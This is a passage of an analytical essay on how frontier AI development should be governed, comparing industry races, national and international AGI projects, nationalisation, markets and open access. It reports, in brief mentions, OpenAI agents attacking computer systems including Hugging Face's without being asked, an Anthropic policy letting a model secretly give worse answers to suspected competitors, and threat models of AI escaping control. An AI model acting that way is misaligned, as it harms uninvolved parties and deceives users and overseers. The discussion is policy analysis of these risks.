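These percentages are not forecasts, since they follow from assumptions rather than data about AI companies. The model may also make a lone team look safer than it would be, because it treats competition as the only reason to skimp on safety and leaves out tight budgets, impatient politicians and other causes of haste.

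### What the companies said in 2026

Anthropic described a trap of this kind when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. After earlier revisions, Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

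In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because, in the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work. Anthropic would start on its own by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But limits on speed would need coordination across the industry and then between governments, and he expected some of that coordination to be legally difficult without government support.

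OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that holds its rivals in place. It also has a reason to say that it can't slow down alone, since this excuses it from trying. The companies' word is therefore weak evidence for that claim, though it may still be true.

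Amodei has since weakened the claim. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He said that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily, and that it had several times given up revenue or part of its lead. He believes that competition can improve safety as well as harm it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The race model rules out this effect by assuming that a team never gains an advantage by being safer. The evidence for the effect is mostly Amodei's own account.

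He proposes rules that would bind several companies, with evaluators to check compliance, but doesn't ask for a merger. He also doesn't want to end the race between states, since he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Shared mistakes and single points of failure

The 58 per cent and 3 per cent in the first table hold only if errors are independent. AI companies' staff probably share some of their mistakes, like the five similar specialists in the jury example. If a shared source accounted for half the variance in their errors, the chance that at least one of five would go ahead with the harmful act would fall to 41 per cent, but the chance that a majority would do so would rise to 11 per cent. If all five made exactly the same errors, the chance would be 16 per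 cent under every rule, however many decision-makers there were. Correlation therefore weakens both the case for taking power from separate actors and the case for preferring a committee to a single commander.

The problem is worse if everyone in the field overestimates the value of new systems by 1, on top of their random errors. A lone actor then goes ahead with the harmful act half the time, as does a majority of five, while the chance that at least one of five does so is 97 per cent. Having fewer actors still helps, but a majority vote is no safer than a lone actor. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance of the harmful act to 3 per cent, and it would block the good act from the first table only 11 per cent of the time, because the shared optimism offsets the rule's caution. To guard against that optimism, a central authority would have to demand unanimity or recruit people who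 start from different assumptions, and it could do either more easily than a market could, if it chose to.

The case for a single project also depends on whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each AI project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control. With five projects, the chance of at least one escape is 23 per cent. If one escape is enough, a single project is safer unless its own risk is above 23 per cent. But other projects might be able to contain the damage, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If a lone project failed, the world wouldn't have that help. Whether one escape is enough probably depends on the danger, since defenders can repair software after an attack but can't revive people killed by an engineered virus.

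A project without rivals would have nobody outside it with both the skill and a motive to expose its mistakes. Amodei used a competitor's failure to argue that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. Employees of a single project might find the same flaws, but reporting them would mean embarrassing their employer, and secrecy might stop anyone else from checking. The race model leaves out this problem because it assumes that a team that wants to be safe knows how, but a careful project with plenty of time could still be wrong about what its system would do.

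Supporters of a single authority can reply that it need not rely on a single team. It could pay several teams to attack one another's systems and admit outside evaluators, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Competitors are also imperfect critics, because they see little of each other's unreleased work and have commercial reasons to hide their own failures. This reply has some merit, but an authority that appoints its own critics can also dismiss them, while a rival company answers to different owners. The critics would be secure only if a court or legislature could stop the authority from removing them.

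## Central command: a national or an international project

The most centralised option is a single project, in which only one organisation, national or international, may develop the most capable AI systems. This differs from nationalisation, which is state ownership of AI companies. A government could own one company and let others compete with it, or it could run a single project through contractors it didn't own. People call for one or the other for several reasons, and some of their aims conflict.

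### Why some people want a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the influential *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he mainly predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, and expects officials to treat it as a decisive weapon once they believe it is coming. He compares this to early 2020, when many leaders dismissed Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, the government loosened export controls, contrary to the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

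He also thinks a project would be better than the alternatives, partly because it would make theft harder. He doubts that a private company could protect a model's weights from an intelligence agency that made stealing them its top priority. A government could vet and monitor researchers much more strictly and put guards around the data centres. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because spies probably saw everything it did. Many of their sources are anonymous and some passages are blacked out, so readers can't judge how much spies stole. Public cases do support their conclusion, such as that of a former Google engineer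 who took AI secrets to Chinese firms.

But better security doesn't necessarily require a government project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an online reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that much of the supply chain for the secret bombers and submarines he uses as comparisons is private and open. The government could protect military uses of AI in a similar way without controlling the whole industry. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests tightening security rules as models improve and having intelligence agencies help companies meet the highest standards. The research organisation RAND had defined five levels of security, and when Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

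Other supporters mainly want to beat China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the programme's aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can give up some of that lead to work on safety. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when safety tests have given ambiguous results and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. The head of a merged project could order a delay that competing companies would find it hard to agree on. He isn't confident that the government would handle such choices well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

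He also objects to executives having this much power at all. He argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon available, an elected government should command it, as it commands the army. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested. He is probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. This argument is about accountability and has little to do with expertise. His proposal would place AI researchers under politicians, so it doesn't support putting specialists in charge.

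In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want nationalisation then, and that an agreement with the government might relieve the pressure for it. Altman's remark shows that the idea of a government project had become respectable in the industry, but he gave no argument for it.

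### Public ownership

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. The DBS podcast *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, in which they discuss their article, also mentions the milder option of the public sector holding a substantial part of the industry's equity. Khanna (2026) sets out their reasons in *Who should own AI?*, a reply in The Business Times that rejects most of them. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because it can produce both electricity and bombs. They fear that a few companies will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public has earned a share of the profits, since it paid for decades of the underlying research and produced much of the data.

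The last of these reasons is about money and doesn't require control. A government could hold non-voting shares and pay the dividends to its citizens, an option Kalash discusses, while the companies kept deciding what to build. Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026) describes a stronger proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders. Companies would pay a 50 per cent levy in stock, and a public fund would use the shares to vote and fill board seats.

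Khanna replies that "AI" covers several layers, from frontier models through chips and data centres to thousands of small firms that build applications. He accepts that the safety argument has some force for frontier models but thinks it barely applies to applications. Even for frontier models, he expects a nationalised lab to be slower and less inventive. Someone who wants to slow AI down might count the slowness as an advantage. He adds that Singapore mostly uses AI that others own and build. If the United States nationalised its labs, they would become accountable to American voters, and Singaporeans would have no more say than before.

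The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the American left to take the AI companies from their owners without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls this a question of sovereignty. He argues that if the companies' warnings are true, a few untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction, and if the warnings are false, the same men are inflating a financial bubble. He wants the public to take over in both cases, though the first calls for guarding a dangerous weapon carefully and the second for prosecuting a fraud.

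Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them. (This is the researcher Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They suspect that the companies may never be sustainably profitable, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors only slightly behind them. The government would split the companies in two. Research would go to national laboratories supervised by Congress, and public utilities would run the computers, much as they supply water or electricity. Staff would earn civil-service salaries, and those who wanted more could leave.

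Schneier and Sanders want openness and less emphasis on AGI, and they would limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit. The Commission wanted the government to reach AGI sooner, and Aschenbrenner wants much more secrecy. They all agree that the state should take over, but they differ so much on what it should do next that one government laboratory couldn't satisfy them all.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that calls for central management or state ownership follow every major technological revolution. That pattern is a reason to ask how AI differs from earlier technologies, but it can't show that AI is no different from them.

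### How a national project would work

Aschenbrenner doubts that AI researchers would become government employees. He expects something like the relationship between the Pentagon and Boeing. The leading labs and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government and merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site to work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and they would have less freedom to leave their jobs. Military uses would stay with the government, but companies could later develop civilian ones, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

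Harris and Harris think security has to be part of the project from the beginning, which would mean building a new data centre. Existing American data centres depend on Chinese components that spies could have tampered with, and moving production of those components to America would take years. Staffing would also be difficult, because many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. The project would lose much of the talent that was supposed to give it a lead if it excluded them, and some might take their skills to China. But admitting them would mean accepting some of the spying risk the project was meant to remove.

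The project would also need a chain of command. Harris and Harris want a system like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear system is an awkward model for this, because a US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide a check through its control of spending. That control works well enough when the project needs large annual budgets, but less well against an order that officials could carry out within hours.

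The president might be able to create much of this without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive make firms take on work it considers necessary for national defence. The president can also decide who gets the materials, services and facilities that work needs. If the government claimed nearly all the advanced chips and data centres for its own project, nobody else in the country could train a frontier model. This would be soft nationalisation, meaning control through contracts, orders and licences without ownership. Companies could challenge such a broad use of the act in court.

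Full nationalisation would probably need Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, though he argued that the Korean War made it necessary. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Ackerman sees the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation, but a court would very likely order the government to pay. In June 2026, Daily Maverick put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, roughly half of what the US government spends in a year. Schneier and Sanders' plan would cost much less, because the government would act only after the companies had lost most of their value. It would also come too late for people who worry mainly about what the companies may build before then.

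### Designs for an international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed international design and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It sets a high bar for AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites, and tentatively considers this design the best feasible arrangement. The next table compares it with two earlier proposals, the Multinational AGI Consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in 2023 and Belfield's partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies.

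| | Multinational AGI Consortium | Allied partnership (Belfield) | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | States that sign up | The US, its allies and companies | Nine founding states; other states and large companies may buy in |
| **Voting** | Joint control by member states | US leadership | Votes follow equity; the US has 52% |
| **Exclusivity** | Nobody else may build advanced AI; narrow AI stays free | Starts as a pilot and later absorbs the remaining projects | Members need approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP |
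| **Access** | Signatories share the benefits fairly | Participants get advanced chips | Members get profits and chips; other states that comply get API access and some profits |
| **Enforcement** | Signatories ban all other advanced development | A separate agreement denies chips to states without certified regulation | States that don't comply lose all AI-related trade |

In Forethought's proposal, the founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The author admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. China could join later but not as a founder, because the author assumes that the United States would refuse. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.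 The threshold of 10^27 FLOP is about 29 times the illustrative training run in the first section.

Forethought argues that a group of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each country would fear domination by the others and demand checks. Also, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of the group is less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. But the median leader matters only if votes are roughly equal. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote even if every other member opposed it.

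The safeguard therefore lies in the rules for major decisions, such as when to release a model or which values to train into it. These need two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them, which makes 67 per cent, just enough. In the main proposal, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, so any four of the eight smaller founders could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves out this condition. Companies may buy up to 23 per cent of the equity but get no votes. If they bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and under the draft treaty could take even major decisions alone.

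Some physical arrangements would also limit the United States. Half the computing would take place abroad, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. The author isn't certain that this is technically feasible. If each leader could use the switches alone, the unilateralist's curse would apply in reverse, because one mistaken government could stop the project.

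The United States might join an international project because its allies would share the cost and provide researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also pressure it to join. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, and others could close their markets to American AI. Forethought thinks such threats become plausible only if leaders believe that superintelligence is near, because they would then fear losing all their power to whoever built it first. American leaders who believed this would also have a stronger reason to keep control for themselves.

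The author wants a monopoly partly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, but the plan begins by speeding up. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could safely pause for a few months. The author would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to stop and start. This trade only makes sense if the members would actually stop. By then they would have spent enormous sums, and a country that hoped for large profits or feared China might vote to continue.

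### A project as the exception to a ban

Only some proposals to limit frontier AI include an international project. Members of the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium would have stopped all other advanced development and done the work together. Under Belfield's proposal, governments would first regulate large training runs at home, then create an international agency to monitor that regulation, then allow exports of advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified, and finally start a joint project. The first three steps could each work without the project.

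Katzke and Futerman prefer a treaty against developing superintelligence. They cite a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants a worldwide halt, said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They think enforcement this strong would be unnecessary if governments understood the danger to themselves.

A joint project gives countries a reason to accept a ban, because they would share the benefits they had agreed not to pursue alone. It could also keep the members' systems ahead of any that a cheat built in secret. It doesn't make the ban easier to police, since inspectors would still have to find forbidden training runs elsewhere. For anyone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, the project also leaves in place the danger the ban was meant to remove. Forethought's project would eventually build superintelligence,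 so it would suit people who want more time, but not people who want governments to stop.

### Whether a race between states defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* takes the assumptions of those who want to race and tries to show that racing would then be irrational. Suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would have to survive three dangers in order to win:

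- **War.** A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project's data centres or chip factories before it succeeded.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could overwhelm every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they couldn't control it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how.
- **Tyranny at home.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

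The danger of war creates a dilemma about secrecy. If a rival's spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and the project gains little, but if they can't, the rival has a stronger reason to attack. The rival would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to leave time for safety work, but by this argument such a lead is the most likely to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were losing such a race regularly attacked, though the game is better evidence of how players reason than of what governments would do.

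They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). A state does better by holding back if

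10q > 2q + (1 − q), which means q > 1/9

So it needs to be only about 11 per cent confident in its rival. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They expect large data centres to be easy to spot, though they accept this would change if developers learned to train such systems on less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If a government valued this at 9, it would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too. Above 10, it would race whatever the rival did. An official who thinks that the United States could control superintelligence, avoid a war and remain a democracy would choose a high number, so the argument would not persuade that official, though the payoffs make the disagreement clear.

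Another of their examples shows how inspections could change a government's mind. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back.

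Leaving development to companies wouldn't remove the danger of an attack. If China would attack a government laboratory that was close to a decisive weapon, it would have nearly the same reason to attack a private one. Rivals would have less reason to attack if AI improved armies gradually, because they would have time to catch up, but that would also weaken the case for a race. A government project that aimed only to prevent theft would be less likely to provoke an attack, provided other governments believed this was its aim.

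They might not, and another objection is that they would centralise too. If the US government merged its leading labs and announced that it meant to win, China would have good reason to do the same. In the previous section's race model, with μ at 1, four companies that are moderately hostile to one another (0.5) run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Merging them into two national projects removes that risk if hostility stays the same. If hostility doubles to 1, as it might between rival armies, the risk returns to 50 per cent.

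Harris and Harris would reply that China has already started. They cite Chinese plans for infrastructure worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for prices, and say these could be the first decisive move towards a nationally coordinated strategy. The qualification matters because a government might spend that much on data centres for ordinary economic reasons. Chinese officials could also see American spending as the start of a national strategy.

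The objection also applies to an allied project. Forethought accepts that its project is less likely than a UN-led one to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. It offers non-member countries that comply a share of the equity and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. China would have to trust that promise from a group that had just built the world's largest AI systems and in which the United States held most of the votes. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, after the allies have absorbed the remaining projects. By then the allies would have more to offer, but their rivals would have had years to build their own projects.

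Supporters reply more convincingly that governments can't promise each other restraint unless they can control their own companies. A treaty with China would be worth little if an American lab could ignore it. But this only justifies the power to stop a training run, which a licensing law would provide without a national laboratory.

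## The case for markets and open access

A licensing law could stop a dangerous training run, but someone would still have to decide which other systems to build and what people may use them for. Supporters of markets doubt that any central body could know enough to decide this well. Some also think wide access to AI makes people safer, because it helps defenders as well as attackers.

### Knowledge scattered among many people

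In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek answered colleagues who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently. He argued that much of the knowledge such a board would need concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and statistics omit them because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

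That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which he can learn from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. A small software company could learn about a shortage of AI chips in the same way. When large models become more expensive, it switches to smaller ones for the tasks they can handle, and no official has to work out which tasks those are.

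Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. Whether a model can help make a virus more infectious is a scientific question, but the nurses on a particular hospital ward know best whether the model is useful there. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against central control of everyday uses than against expert control of a few dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't support control by a few dominant companies, since he saw monopoly as a halfway house between planning and competition that "few like when they see it".

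### What AI lets a headquarters know

AI may weaken Hayek's argument by letting a central office gather and process knowledge that used to stay local. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines this with a model of a headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain. A manager has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes if she owns her café than if headquarters does, because the knowledge also raises what she could earn without the chain. In the model, local ownership is better as long as she can't pass her knowledge on.

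The answer can change once software can record what she knows. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the ordinary return that she could get without headquarters. N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that headquarters can keep track of. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certainly better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

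With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by about 4.8 if headquarters can keep track of only 25 cafés, but by only about 1.2 if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this shift in retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields' shops followed instructions from a central computer system on when to bake cookies and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office later decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Much of this happened before modern AI, and cheaper information was probably not the only cause.

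Even so, some knowledge would stay local. People still handle rare cases with little data better than AI does, and they are often better at reading a customer's expression. Distance can also keep knowledge local, since a radio signal takes minutes to reach a rover on Mars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves, though they think local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods. If headquarters takes the benefit of what managers learn about their neighbourhoods, managers may stop learning, and headquarters will eventually have less to copy.

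Their model is about companies and applies less to governments. Walmart can run its stores centrally and still lose customers to a competitor with better-run stores. A national AI authority would have no competitor at home, so its mistakes would be harder to notice.

### Catching up and discovering

Central direction has sometimes worked well. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, argues that it suits countries that are catching up, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. But at the technological frontier, nobody knows which idea will succeed, so it helps to have many people trying different ones.

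After the Second World War, the Soviet economy grew so fast that the American economist Paul Samuelson predicted it would overtake that of the United States. The Soviet Union later tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. Zelenograd had plenty of good scientists, but government officials directed their work, while engineers in California moved between start-ups running many experiments at once.

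Japan's carmakers held stakes in their suppliers and coordinated closely with them. By 1980 their workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes, which helped companies turn Western inventions into cheap and reliable products. When software became more important than hardware, the same close-knit groups of companies crowded out newcomers, and American start-ups such as Apple and Microsoft pulled ahead.

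Frey chose these cases, and the Soviet Union differed from the United States in many ways besides how it organised research. Japan's groups were made up of private companies, so they are as much a warning about cartels as about governments. The American success also depended partly on government action. Antitrust officials made IBM sell its software separately from its hardware and broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly, shortly before the commercial internet took off.

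Frey expects the next breakthroughs in AI to come from new ideas rather than from larger models. In 2025 he pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years but still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning. That evidence is now out of date. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original version of the test in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. New training methods probably account for part of the gain, which would fit Frey's view, but a large company made the model. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), he still maintained that the era of scaling was ending. His argument is also about how to make more discoveries, so it has little force for people who want fewer of them for a while.

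### Favouritism and censorship

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute adds the political objection that officials who control an industry have to decide which companies to support, so companies work to please the officials. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn had warned that regulators responsible for an industry come to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. When President Carter asked him to reform the board in the late 1970s, Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would work, and he helped abolish it.

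Thierer thinks the danger is greater with AI because it produces and spreads information. An official with power over an AI company could influence how its models answer political questions. Thierer points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, and that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. He would rely on broad taxes and on rules that apply to every industry, rather than on state ownership.

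The airline example supports only part of his case. Abolishing the board ended control over routes and fares, but the government kept inspecting aircraft for safety. This is a reason to keep an AI regulator away from prices and commercial favours. That would be difficult if the regulator also licensed new models, because refusing a licence protects existing companies. His point about speech counts most against state ownership and case-by-case approval, because officials have less room to make threats when a published standard determines whether a model passes.

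### Private companies with owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to private companies while letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies and could stop development until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to seize them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. To discourage the government from breaking these promises, the companies could keep some data centres abroad.

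Bostrom prefers this to nationalisation partly because company law and property rights already exist and people are used to them. Influential investors would also have a personal reason to defend the arrangement. Rival countries that owned shares would gain if an American company succeeded, so they might race a little less hard, though he doesn't expect this to make them give up their own projects at present. He also thinks a company and a government that can each check the other are safer than a project run by the security services.

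Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. Even if every American had an equal stake in the project, the Gini coefficient for ownership worldwide would be about 0.96, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for the world's shareholdings at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal.

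Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. In Bostrom's example, different classes of share carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and founders might receive the last kind. If founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all of that kind, and everyone else held shares with one vote each, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives these share classes only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but founders have little reason to agree.

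He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could deny advanced chips to that company's competitors and let it buy them up, creating a single privately owned project. In either case, investors powerful enough to prevent nationalisation might also be able to prevent a pause that would lower the value of their shares.

### Many defenders

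The safety argument for wide access starts from the limits of controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a request for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. If the model refuses, honest users lose a useful tool, whereas mail filters and browser warnings work against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, the corresponding defences are checks on people who order synthetic DNA or dangerous materials.

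Defenders can also use AI. A bank can use it to examine its own software from the inside and repair a fault before anybody exploits it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long searched for faults on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became standard tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

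They prefer resilience (the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks) to nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities scarce). Open models are only months behind closed ones, so they think nonproliferation can delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps research itself, much as the US government once tried to restrict encryption. Resilience requires funding for hospitals, schools and power grids, and cooperation between many agencies. They suspect that governments neglect it because it is easier to give orders to a few companies.

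In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner warns that proving control would fail doesn't remove the danger. She treats the time before a new capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders can prepare. If the buffer is four to seven months, a hospital that needs a year to replace its software will still be exposed for five to eight months. Biology is harder to defend, because an attacker might need only one DNA supplier that doesn't check its customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

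Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading powerful AI would be dangerous if it could escape human control. They consider such a catastrophe speculative, partly because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. But a system can do harm before anyone decides to trust it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still taking part in a test, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems.

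In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski wants more researchers to look for such problems. He writes that "safety is error correction" and objects to scientists needing a company's permission to reach the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that let its model secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. He proposes a research commons, funded partly by governments and charities, with its own computing power and access to the best models. He rejects the idea of openness at all costs, and a commons could admit outside critics without publishing every model's weights.

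### Who pays for a catastrophe

A developer can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion could spend $1 billion to make a $10 trillion disaster less likely by one chance in a thousand. On average, the precaution would save the world $10 billion but the company at most $100 million. The company would have a financial reason to skip it, and its prices would not include the risk to strangers.

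Even full liability, the usual remedy for harm caused by companies, would fail here because the company couldn't pay. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less for safer models. In the example, the company would take the precaution once its policy covered more than $1 trillion of damage. Private insurers probably couldn't pay that much, and they have no record of such disasters to base premiums on.

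Liability works better for smaller harms with a clear cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where people can often trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, whose effects researchers still dispute. They concede that market forces arguably failed with social media. Harm from an open model would often be hard to trace too, since someone other than the developer might have altered the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025 that liability and insurance rules for AI were still to come. Europe's new product-liability law is a start, though victims still have to show that a product was defective.

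### A market with few sellers

Frey reported in 2025 that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 per cent of the commercial market for language models. Nvidia supplied about 92 per cent of the specialised chips used to train them. Anthropic's growth since then has probably reduced the alliance's share, but the frontier still belongs to a few companies. Markets may keep it that way even without government help. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher who opposes any monopoly on intelligence, public or private, points out that better models need ever more computing power, which few can afford.

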